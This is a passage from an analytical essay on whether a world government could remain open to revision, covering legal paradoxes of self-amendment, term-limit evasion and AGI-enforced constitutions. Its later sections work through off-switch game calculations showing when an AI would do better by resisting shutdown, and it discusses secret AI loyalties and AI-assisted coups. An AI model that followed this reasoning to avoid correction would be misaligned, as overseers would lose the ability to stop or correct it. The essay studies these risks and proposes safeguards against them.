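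Suppose, following his estimates, that unifying the world raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%. Suppose also that it removes all risk of a war that ends civilization, and that the two disasters are equally bad. Unification is then worthwhile if the chance of such a war without it is more than about 25% over the thousand years, or roughly 1 in 3,500 each year. Nobody knows whether the real risk is that high. A world government might also fight a civil war with the same weapons, which would weaken the case for unification.

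Competition also does slower harm, because it rewards whatever helps a society expand, which may not be what makes life in it good. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favored hierarchical political organization and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. This could happen without anyone deciding that hierarchy was better.

Even a small advantage in growth can decide the outcome. Imagine that a relaxed society has 90% of the world's output and grows by 1% a year, while a driven one has 10% and grows by 2%. After 500 years the driven society has about 94%, even if everyone in it is miserable.

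Rival states are better at correcting a government's weakness than its cruelty. Caplan observed that totalitarian methods work well for goals a state can reach by mobilizing resources, and that Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by putting them ahead of everything else. He also thought many authoritarian governments, which control less of life than totalitarian ones, can safely allow foreign contact because their citizens are reasonably prosperous. Competition gives such governments little reason to become freer.

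### Rivals that cannot change one another

A world with several powers can also get stuck. Caplan discussed the three totalitarian states that are always at war in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Officials who looked abroad would find the same misery as at home, and each regime could use its enemies to keep its followers fervent. Foreign examples help a country correct itself only if some other country is better. Caplan thought this was more likely with more countries, since any one of them might liberalize and make the others look bad.

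In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes another way for a divided world to become fixed. When defense is much easier than attack, even weak powers can hold their territory. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways around them. But once people have invented nearly everything they ever will, such an advantage might last. Conquest would then no longer cause political change, and the powers could keep whatever they had at that point.

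One example is the star systems that early settlers might keep indefinitely. If governments auctioned them instead, the richest buyers would get most of them. Owners might later trade or give some away, but MacAskill expects the original division to very strongly influence the final one.

Most of Bostrom's five processes would fail in this world, even though it has no singleton. Nobody could intervene in a badly governed territory. Its rulers could fall behind economically without risking conquest, close their borders to stop emigration, and do without foreign technology if they already had everything they needed. Isolation would no longer have the drawback Caplan found, that stronger neighbors eventually overwhelm a hermit kingdom. Foreign examples would still exist, but rulers could try to hide them from their people.

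Powers can correct one another by force only if they are vulnerable to one another, and that vulnerability also makes war possible. A world of invulnerable powers would be more peaceful, and one power's mistakes would not affect everyone the way a bad singleton's would. But people born under the worst of those powers would benefit from the others only if they could leave and another power would let them in.

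## Whether a rule for changing the rules can bind or abolish itself

A world order might also resist revision for a logical reason. Its charter needs a rule for changing its rules, and the order is fully revisable only if people can use that rule to change the rule itself. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can do this without contradiction. If they are right, every legal order has at least one rule that nobody can lawfully change, even if its officials want to.

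### Ross's puzzle

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross set out the difficulty in the journal *Mind* in 1969. Imagine that the world federation's voters use its two-thirds procedure to lower the threshold for amendments to three fifths. Ross treated legal change as a kind of deduction, so the new threshold would have to follow from the charter and the facts about the vote:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least two thirds of voters approve it.
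2. At least two thirds of voters have approved a new rule, under which an amendment is valid if and only if at least three fifths approve it.
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid if and only if at least three fifths of voters approve it.

An amendment with 62% support is invalid under line 1 but valid under line 3. Consistent premises can't validly lead to a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so the new threshold seems to have no legal basis.

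The philosopher Peter Suber wrote a book about this problem, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). In the chapter *Self-Application*, he notes that the contradiction also arises when a convention acting under the old procedure replaces the entire constitution with one that has a different rule of change. It doesn't arise when an amendment only renumbers the articles. Ross's argument is therefore a problem for changes to the federation's amending rule and some replacements of its charter, but not for the repeal of a tax or the removal of a government.

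Ross knew that countries do change their amending rules. He concluded that the authority for the change must come from outside those rules, and proposed an unwritten rule that is above every constitution and that nobody can amend. It requires people to obey the authority that the amending clause sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", then to obey each successor until it points out another. In the federation, the unwritten rule would make the three-fifths threshold valid, and the old clause would only identify that threshold.

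If Ross was right, every legal order is already both permanent and open to revision, because one rule never changes and people can change all the others. But his rule only transfers authority to a successor. It has no provision for an authority to end itself without one, so the federation could dissolve only if the independent states that followed it counted as successors.

There is also little reason to believe that Ross's rule exists. His only evidence was that he needed it to avoid a contradiction. Suber objects in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that this need may be a good reason to make a law but not to think that one already exists. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster imagined a nation that amended its amending clause in each of 100 generations without ever thinking of Ross's rule. It would be odd to say that this nation had been obeying the rule.

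### Rules with dates

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already answered an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964. He thought that the old rule and the new one do not conflict, because they apply to different periods. People use the original procedure until they replace it, and use the new procedure after that. With dates added, the federation's argument might run like this:

1. Whatever procedure people adopt by the procedure then in force is itself in force from that moment until they replace it in the same way.
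2. Until the vote in 2050, the procedure in force requires two thirds.
3. In 2050, two thirds of voters adopt a procedure that requires three fifths.
4. Therefore, from 2050 until the next replacement, the procedure in force requires three fifths.

An amendment with 62% support fails in 2049 and passes in 2051, and no line contradicts any other.

Ross did not accept this. According to Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, he replied that dates remove only the legal conflict between the rules. He held that their contents still contradict each other, which is why the later rule displaces the earlier one. Ross also considered a clause that allowed amendment only by a certain process "until by this process it is decided otherwise", and said the added words made no difference.

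But dates are part of what the rules mean. "It is raining in Paris on Monday" and "It is not raining in Paris on Tuesday" contradict each other only if we leave out the days. Suber himself thinks a carefully worked-out logic with dates would probably avoid the contradiction.

Ross's remaining objection is that the old rule would have to support the new one after the old rule had lapsed. The legal philosopher J. M. Finnis called this "transtemporal validation". Ross rejected it because a deduction proves nothing once we withdraw one of its premises. Yet the dated argument relies only on the premise that the requirement was two thirds up to the vote in 2050, and this remains true after the requirement has changed. Similarly, a judge keeps her post when the minister who appointed her retires. But a court usually closes when the legislature repeals the statute that created it.

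Legal systems therefore need a way to settle which acts remain valid after the authority behind them ends, and line 1 of the dated argument does this. Line 1 has no date and looks rather like Ross's unwritten rule. Hart's reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why line 1 holds or whether people could change it.

### Acceptance instead of deduction

Suber found his explanation in another of Hart's works, *The Concept of Law* (1961), where Hart argued that a legal system's most basic rules are law because people accept them as law. Officials use them to decide what else is law, and most citizens comply. On this view, the three-fifths rule would be valid because officials and citizens treat it as valid after the vote, whether or not anyone can deduce it from the old charter.

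Suber argues that deduction could never have been the source of all law. If every new law had to follow from existing laws, legislators could only announce what was already law. And if every law needed an earlier law to support it, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws, which no law has. He compares a constitution to a contract with a clause that forbids the parties to revoke it. The parties can still agree to replace that clause, because the contract's authority came from their agreement.

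Suber also had evidence from the United States. By 1990, 47 of the 50 states had used their amending clauses to change those same clauses. No court had ever struck down such a change, and nobody had challenged one as contradictory. The federal clause had never been amended, so it provided no evidence. Suber concluded that this kind of amendment is clearly lawful, and that any paradox in it makes no legal difference.

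His evidence is good on the legal question. It doesn't show that Ross's logic was wrong, because no judge had to consider that logic. But people who want the federation to last and remain correctable need only the legal result.

However, Suber's answer makes the validity of an amendment depend on whose acceptance counts. Suber observes in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance* that Hart sometimes wrote as if only officials had to accept the basic rules, and sometimes as if citizens did too. Citizens may contribute mostly by acquiescing, and often don't know what the law is. Hart required acceptance to be voluntary, but he meant to explain what makes a rule law, not whether people have good reason to obey it.

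In an ordinary country, officials who ignored a valid amendment might face strikes or a rebellion, so widespread compliance is some evidence of what people will tolerate. A singleton can defeat a rebellion, so if its officials kept using the two-thirds threshold after voters had adopted three fifths, most people might comply because they saw no alternative. Paine's complaint that consent means little where nobody may refuse would apply here. An observer using Hart's test might well find that two thirds was still the law.

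Suber also holds that no legal rule is strictly unchangeable, since people might stop accepting any of them. A population could decide to recognize some other source of law, such as a sacred text, but Suber argues in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that it could always reverse this decision. If so, a founding generation can't make its charter legally permanent even by unanimous vote, and can at most affect what later generations will accept.

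### Continuing and self-embracing power

Lawyers often say that a legislature can make any law it likes. Hart pointed out that this could mean two things. A legislature with continuing power can make or repeal any law at any time, except one that would permanently reduce its successors' power. A legislature with self-embracing power can make that kind of law too, but it then permanently loses some or all of its power.

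Suber connects this distinction with the old question of whether an omnipotent being could limit itself. An amending power either can't make a rule that it can never repeal, which is already a limit on its power, or it can make one and would then be unable to repeal it.

The British Parliament is the usual example of continuing power, so its promise of submission "for ever" did not stop later Parliaments from amending the Bill of Rights. Hart thought the kind of power a legislature has is a question of fact, to be answered by looking at how its courts and officials behave. John Stuart Mill in effect defined personal liberty as a continuing power when he denied that people are free if they may sell themselves into slavery.

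The world federation could give its voters either kind of power:

| Proposed change | Voters with continuing power | Voters with self-embracing power |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the amending majority | Allowed | Allowed |
| Replace the charter | Allowed if voters can replace it again | Allowed |
| Dissolve the federation for good | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Give a ruler power that no later vote can remove | Not allowed | Allowed, once |

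With continuing power, each generation of voters has the same authority as the one before. Voters could try independence for fifty years, as long as a later vote of the whole world could restore the federation. But they could not dissolve it permanently, because this would end their joint power over it. Such a federation is permanent on the guarantee reading, at least in law, and open to every other kind of revision. The minimal core's rule against giving anyone power that later citizens couldn't take back has much the same effect.

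If the voters' power is self-embracing, the federation fits the ability reading, because they can end it. They can also vote once to end their own control while keeping the federation, which would then be permanent but no longer revisable.

Repealing the rule of change without replacing it would also leave no lawful way to alter any tax, office or border in the charter, even though the repeal might look like a step toward dissolving the federation. Founders who want citizens to be able to end the order must therefore provide for dissolution separately from repeal of the rule of change.

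Suber notes that self-embracing power can turn itself into continuing power, but not the reverse. Founders unsure which is better could start with self-embracing power and let a later generation decide whether to give up the option of dissolving. This keeps more choices open, but until then voters might use the same power to install a tyrant.

Continuing power also protects less than its definition suggests. According to Suber's *Omnipotence and Immutability*, Hart thought that a parliament with this power could not make a law unrepealable, but could require its successors to follow a special, difficult procedure to repeal it. There is no obvious limit to how difficult that procedure could be. Suppose amendments need the approval of 134 of the federation's 200 regions, and 134 of them vote to raise the number to 199. Later voters can still restore the old threshold, but any two regions can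 block them. If each region independently had a 90% chance of wanting it back, the chance that at least 199 would agree is about 1 in 61 million. A charter that forbids permanent limits on the voters would also need to forbid extreme thresholds.

### Unamendable clauses

Many constitutions now place some provisions beyond amendment. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 had at least one unamendable provision, as did 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988 and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. These figures don't measure whether the clauses worked, and they leave out countries where judges have found limits on amendment that the text doesn't mention.

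The best-known clause is Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949, which Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, trace to experience under the Weimar Constitution. In March 1933 the Reichstag, under threats and with the Communist deputies excluded, gave up much of its own power. It used the Weimar amending procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of Germany into states, the states' basic part in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

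Germany's Constitutional Court has treated Article 79(3) as a real limit, but has never struck down an amendment for breaking it. In 1970, over the dissent of three judges, it upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without ordinary court review. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, though lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would constrain the new constitution. In 2009 the court held that Germany could not join a European federal state without such a decision by the people.

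India's constitution had no such clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), seven of the thirteen Supreme Court judges nevertheless held that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The next day, the government passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice. In 1976 Parliament used its amending power to declare that the power had no limits and that no court could review its use. The Supreme Court struck this amendment down in 1980, reasoning that a body with limited power can't use it to acquire unlimited power.

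Roznai defends limits of this kind by distinguishing two powers. The people have a primary power to establish a constitution, and they delegate a secondary power to whatever body may amend it. Because its power is delegated, that body can't use it to destroy the foundations of the constitution it came from. This explains how an amending power can rank above ordinary legislative power and still have limits. It also means an unamendable clause doesn't bind the people, who may always establish a new constitution.

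According to the doctrine Roznai revives, the people exercise their primary power in revolutionary circumstances, outside the existing constitution. They could do so in Germany or India, because either state could fall. A singleton could defeat a revolution, so a federation that copied Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which protects certain principles from amendment, would also need something like Article 146, under which the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

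### Repealing the protection first

An unamendable clause may protect other provisions but not itself. If so, people can repeal the clause by ordinary amendment and then change what it protected.

Article V of the US Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't explicitly protect this clause from amendment. On a literal reading, two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states could delete the clause, then use the same procedure to give California more senators than Wyoming. Suber notes in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that most commentators think the clause implicitly protects itself, since it would otherwise have little point, but nobody has tested this in court.

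Some places have come closer to a test:

- New Mexico allowed changes to its main amending section only through a convention. In 1970, as Suber recounts in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the clause that imposed this requirement. Three attempts to repeal it failed at the polls.
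- In an Israeli case that *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes, changing one article directly takes a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of the Knesset can first change the article that protects it.
- Portugal's constitution of 1976 listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its unamendable principles. In 1989 parliament altered the list, and in the same revision removed the ban on reversing nationalizations.

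The Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho defended this route, calling it "double amendment". *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) examines the theory together with Ross's puzzle. Defenders of double amendment can argue that each step follows the written procedure. Critics answer that it defeats the purpose of the clause, and that drafters would hardly have protected a rule from one vote but not from two.

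Drafters can try to prevent the double amendment by adding a second clause to protect the first, but then they need a third to protect the second, and so on. It is simpler to write a clause that covers itself, such as Suber's example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". The UN Charter's amendment rule protects itself in a weaker way, since changing it requires the consent of the five permanent members whose veto it preserves.

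Ross also objected to self-reference. Asking which statement "this statement is false" refers to leads back to the same words endlessly, so he concluded that such sentences are meaningless. Hart replied that a clause can refer to itself without trouble if it also refers to something else. For example, the words "nothing in this section, including this sentence" refer to a definite piece of text. Hart seems clearly right, and Ross later allowed an exception for sentences of this kind.

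### Honduras and the limits of a text

The Honduran constitution of 1982 explicitly closed the double-amendment route. It barred former presidents from serving again, and made both that bar and the clause protecting it unamendable. An official who even proposed changing the bar would immediately lose office and be disqualified from public office for ten years.

In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court declared the bar inapplicable, agreeing with a former president and a group of legislators that it violated their rights to free expression and political participation. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed and replaced four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012. Hernández, who had since become president, ran for re-election in 2017 and won a disputed vote.

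In *Author Interview*, Roznai describes work with David Landau and Rosalind Dixon on how powerful politicians misuse the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments for their own purposes. In Honduras, the court went further than striking down an amendment and set aside a provision of the original constitution. A clause against amendment would not have prevented this, because nobody amended the text. The judges changed only the provision's effect, and elected judges could weaken the minimal core in the same way.

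New Mexico had a similar but less dramatic case in 1970, when its legislature proposed eight constitutional amendments in a year when, in the opinion of two attorneys general, it had no power to propose any. The attorney general at the time doubted that a court would cancel the amendments if the voters ratified them, because the people would have expressed their will. The constitution's wording did not settle the matter in either place. Acceptance overrode a procedural rule in favor of the voters in New Mexico and helped a president stay in office in Honduras.

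A singleton that lasts and can still revise its rule of change is therefore logically possible. Once the rules have dates, the federation can replace one threshold with another any number of times without contradiction. It can also have an amending rule that covers everything but itself. The only logically impossible combination is for voters to always keep the power to change everything and also have the power to make something unchangeable. Founders have to choose between these powers, and under Suber's theory even their choice remains law only while people accept it.

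A careful charter is still useful because judges, soldiers and voters can compare what officials do with what it requires. In a country whose government could fall, a clear breach may persuade enough of them to resist. In a singleton, the charter can state clearly that the threshold for amendments is now three fifths, but if 62% of voters then approve an amendment to dismiss the ruling council, the amendment will take effect only if those who control the police apply the new threshold.

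## Whether those who could block correction would accept it

A valid vote to dismiss the federation's ruling council legally requires it to leave, but doesn't give voters the power to remove it. In most countries, if a president ignores a majority's vote, the majority can threaten to drive him out. The citizens of a singleton can't, so they depend on whoever would win a fight being willing to respect the result.

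Nobody has observed how the rulers of a singleton behave. But many presidents still commanded an army when their constitution required them to leave office, and their behavior is some evidence of what powerful people do when the rules go against them.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed countries that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000. They found 234 occasions in 106 countries, up to August 2018, when a president's last permitted term ran out. They wrote a memo on each country from news reports and scholarship. They counted an attempt to evade the limit if somebody took a formal step, such as starting an amendment, or if the president took less formal steps that caused serious unrest.

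| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Versteeg and colleagues write that about a third of incumbents tried, but their own counts, 60 attempts on 234 occasions, give 26%. They put the share at about half outside the strongest democracies.

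So on roughly three quarters of these occasions, nobody made a recorded attempt to keep the president in office. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that all these presidents were willing to go. The survey counts Jerry Rawlings of Ghana among those who made no attempt, but he admitted that he had wanted to stay and said he never tried because he knew he would fail. Some presidents like him would presumably stay if nobody could make them leave.

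None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright, and in 46 of them the leader had first come to power through democratic elections. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents prefer to amend the term limit because a valid amendment puts them on firm legal ground. That matters to a president who needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and voters, but a ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would have less reason to seek legal cover.

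Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned the legislature. In Zambia, President Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due in parliament, when he realized it might lose. Only one national court halted an attempt: Colombia's Constitutional Court, which kept Álvaro Uribe from a third term. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

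A singleton could defeat the kind of resistance that stopped most of these presidents. The result might resemble what happened in Cameroon in 2008, when riots broke out, partly over a proposed amendment to abolish term limits. President Biya used force, dozens of people died, and the amendment passed.

Founders might get more compliance by requiring rulers to leave office only for a time. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with such a limit than with a permanent one because they can hope to return. Other political forces can grow stronger in the meantime. The federation could likewise let a defeated council run again after one term. However, a ruler who expects to return may install a placeholder, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, which gives rivals little chance to grow stronger.

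### Democracies in decline

Rulers can also weaken the means of correction during their terms, without breaking any deadline. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tracks this with ratings from thousands of scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) uses an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1 to identify countries where small annual changes, of more than 0.01, add up to more than 0.1 within several years. By this measure, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic.

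Of those 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) no longer are. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. Their count supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it covers only declines still under way and so leaves out Brazil and Poland, which have reversed theirs. But eight of the 13 surviving democracies entered the list only this year or last, so some may still break down.

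The total has fallen from a record 50 in 2021. Nord and colleagues warn that the wave may not be over, since later data may add countries to the total and some declines ended only because the country had become a stable autocracy, as in Russia and Türkiye.

The methods these governments use are more relevant to a singleton than the totals. Of the 44 governments, 32 censored the media, which was the most common method, and 30 repressed civil society. Over the decade to 2025, freedom of expression worsened in twice as many countries as the quality of elections did. In the United States, Nord and colleagues find that their score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the electoral parts of their index were stable. These are expert judgments, and people will dispute some of them. But they fit a pattern in which rulers keep holding elections while making it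 harder for voters to learn what the government has done or to organize against it.

### A constitution enforced by machines

All these rulers depended on other people. Soldiers had to be willing to fire, and clerks to announce a false count. Machines could take over both jobs. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill condenses the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* into four steps by which a dominant power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

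1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI enough power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police machine might obey the constitution, stop people from building machines that don't, and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
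4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the systems now at work, which have learned a great deal since, still have the goal they started with.

Nobody yet knows how to do the first step reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think it is probably achievable with enough time and investment, partly because the AGI would need only human-level ability. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, since it could forbid competing systems.

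For the fourth step, they suggest testing systems in simulated crises that the systems can't tell from real ones. Inspectors could also examine a system's internal computations. If the system seemed to be working out whether it was in a test, that would be a warning sign.

MacAskill's four steps don't include a way to amend the constitution, and founders who wanted one would have to adjust each step. The AGI's goal would have to be to enforce the constitution currently in force, which could change only by the procedure it contains. This applies the dated rule of change from Hart's answer to Ross to a machine. The enforcers would have to act on each new text, even against the council that had been giving them orders. The stored copies would need an up-to-date record of amendments, or a copy restored after an earthquake might start enforcing laws that voters had repealed.

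The check against the original is the hardest to adjust. Suppose voters lower the amending threshold from two thirds to three fifths in 2050, then in 2060 approve a new limit on the council's powers with 62% in favor. The working system enforces the limit. Inspectors then reload the original, which has only the two-thirds rule, and it reports that its successor is enforcing an invalid amendment. Without further information, the original can't distinguish a system that has followed the voters from a corrupted one.

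### Who judges whether an amendment is genuine

Someone therefore has to tell the original about the 2050 vote. If the working system does, it supplies the evidence for its own inspection. If officials do, whoever keeps the record of votes can invent or erase an amendment.

Finnveden and colleagues propose giving a difficult case to several copies of the original. Each copy would hear the evidence in a different order, and then they would compare conclusions. This protects well against random errors and the influence of any one presentation, but not against a forged record given to all the copies.

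They also think an institution with complex goals would probably favor a central source of interpretation. Other systems would mostly check that each machine intends to follow the center's rulings. The center could settle unclear cases for everyone, so different parts of the institution wouldn't end up enforcing different constitutions. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure and suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

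They also say that if an argument kept causing an institution's systems to disagree, the institution could choose an imperfect but safe option, then use simpler systems to recognize the argument and keep it away from the others. A persuasive case for amending the constitution might well be such an argument. An institution that was afraid enough of drift could therefore suppress the best reasons for changing its rules, and its own checks would show no problem.

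MacAskill's expectation about human control is no more reassuring. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, he writes that the governing board's authority over an AGI project would most obviously apply when the constitution is unclear or somebody wants to change it. The board would then judge whether amendments that might remove it are valid.

Founders could give the judge less to decide. Five bodies that distrust one another, including the opposition parties, might count the votes separately, and the machines would act on any result that at least four of the bodies reported. This would deal with forged ballots fairly well. The judge would still have to decide whether someone had deceived or frightened the voters, and who counts as a voter.

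### Citizens made to agree

That last question matters because rulers might design future voters to agree with them, as in the dictatorship MacAskill fears. He expects most new beings after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator whose citizens were certain never to rebel wouldn't need to watch them. His regime could be much less oppressive in that respect than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, but harder to correct.

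If an amendment takes two thirds of the votes, the ruler could block it by designing slightly more than one third of the voters. Suppose that designed citizens, who always support the council, replace 2% of the electorate each year, and that none of them die. They exceed one third after 17 years. From then on, an amendment would fail even if every other voter supported it. After 26 years, the designed citizens could win any election by themselves.

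The council could do this without forging ballots or silencing critics. Experts who rated the country might find its elections clean and its press free, even though the elections would correct nothing.

People could also do this to themselves, which a law against designing other people wouldn't prevent. MacAskill imagines a zealot who chooses to become unshakably certain of a religion, and a party member who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to do the same with whatever opinions were respectable at the time. Some of these preferences would be self-protecting, because a person who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting it, has no reason to undo the change.

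One objection is that every society shapes its children, and nobody concludes that elections are therefore meaningless. But education doesn't reliably control what people believe. Children of believers become atheists, and children of party officials become dissidents. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it depends on new minds arriving without too much pressure on what they will believe. Designing those minds would be a threat because it might control their beliefs more reliably than education does.

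The minimal core seemed to need a rule against designing citizens. That rule couldn't ban instilling values altogether, since a mind has to start with some. It could forbid designers to instill loyalty to particular rulers, parties or laws, and could stop any one organization from designing more than a small share of the electorate. Asking designed citizens whether they approve of their design would be useless, because a successful design would make them say yes. So the rule would have to bind designers before they started, and someone else would have to be able to inspect their work.

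### The off-switch game

Powerful people or machines might accept correction because they think they could be wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action is good. In the simplest version, the human knows whether it is.

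Let U be the value of the action. Acting at once is worth the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0. Waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

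Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot defers to a perfect overseer, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Now suppose the overseer errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

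If the overseer errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3, and the robot does better by acting. The break-even error rate is 30%, at which both options are worth 4.

More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted.

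| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring to one who errs 10% of the time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

An agent that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and to lose by deferring to an imperfect one. Because this calculation uses the agent's own confidence, a machine that is certain but mistaken will resist correction as firmly as one that is right.

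A government that is unsure whether its policy works has a reason to let voters judge it. That reason weakens as the government becomes more confident in the policy or trusts the voters' judgment less. A government that surrounds itself with people who agree with it is likely to become more confident without becoming more accurate.

But the robot in the game has no interest of its own in staying switched on, and governments usually want to stay in office. Suppose the council cares about the public as the robot does but also values keeping office at b. If it ignores the voters, it gets 4 + b. If it defers to perfect voters, who will remove it in the 30% of cases where its policy is harmful, it gets 7 + 0.7b. It therefore refuses to defer if b is greater than 10, the policy's value to the public if it succeeds. A ruler who expected to govern for centuries, or feared prison after leaving office,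 might easily value office that much.

Ryan Carey later argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that, even for robots, the result isn't robust to mistakes by the programmers. If they give the robot a range of goals that people might have but leave out the true one, the robot may become sure of a wrong goal. It then learns nothing from an order to switch off, and carries on. Carey suggested looking for systems that would obey a shutdown command on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works properly.

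In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. They found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, because it has information the human lacks. Governments make the same argument when they say that voters would agree with them if they could see the secret files, a claim that is sometimes true but that voters usually can't check.

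Carey's suggestion seems the better model for a constitution. The machine in MacAskill's four steps might have no doubts about its goal, so doubt couldn't be its reason to obey voters. It would have to obey valid votes because the constitution required it to, even if it thought the voters were wrong, so it would also carry out their mistakes.

### Safeguards on those who enforce

Founders can also make it harder for rulers to refuse correction. Drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought's essay on improving the future describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or the group might have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup. The proposed protections include AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup,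 military AI from several providers, oversight by several branches of government, and limits on what even senior executives can access.

South Korea shows why it matters whether enforcers put the law before their leader. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside that night to vote to lift martial law, and the troops withdrew. An army that cared only about its commander's wishes could have kept the members out. If machines replaced those soldiers, they would have to be designed to be at least as reluctant to follow an unlawful order.

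Enforcers who obey the law are less useful against rulers who change it. Most of the 40 successful evasions of term limits rested on an amendment, a new constitution or a court ruling. An army of machines that always obeyed the law would probably have protected the presidents involved from the crowds. Letting the machines reject amendments that seemed abusive would also let them block genuine ones.

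The charter might avoid much of this problem with a narrow rule that any change to a limit on officeholders applies only to people who have never held the office. A machine could apply this rule by checking a list of names, without judging anyone's motives. Under this rule, most of the 25 successful amendments would not have helped the presidents who wanted them. Presidents could still install a placeholder or find a friendly court, and the rule would need protection against repeal.

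Using several independent enforcers protects against secret loyalties. Suppose the federation has five separate forces, each with a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the council, and the council needs three of them to stay in power illegally. If the chances are independent, the council has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If all five forces run on copies of one company's model, either all or none are secretly loyal, and the council's chance rises to 10%. If five providers trained their systems on the same data or bought the same component, the risk would be somewhere in between.

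Independent enforcers might also disagree about who won an election, and then fight. The federation could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that a ruling by any three forces binds the other two. But those three could then defeat everyone else, so the dilemma about threats applies to them. Dividing force still makes a seizure of power harder to organize, because more parties have to join and any of them might expose the plan.

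Founders could also make it possible to remove the council without force. To stay in power after losing an election, a council needs the machines to act for it, while the voters may only need them to stop obeying it. Each machine's duty to obey the council could end automatically on election day and resume only when the independent counts showed the same winner. Duties such as guarding dangerous weapons would continue in the meantime. This arrangement favors the voters, but a council that could keep the counts from agreeing would cause a deadlock, and might then offer to restore order.

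All of these arrangements require powerful people to accept limits on themselves, which they are more likely to do before they know who will control the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate its own development. They suggest starting by spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If one government then broke the agreement, the others could withhold what they controlled, at least until that government could build replacements.

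## Whether an order open to change stays open over very long periods

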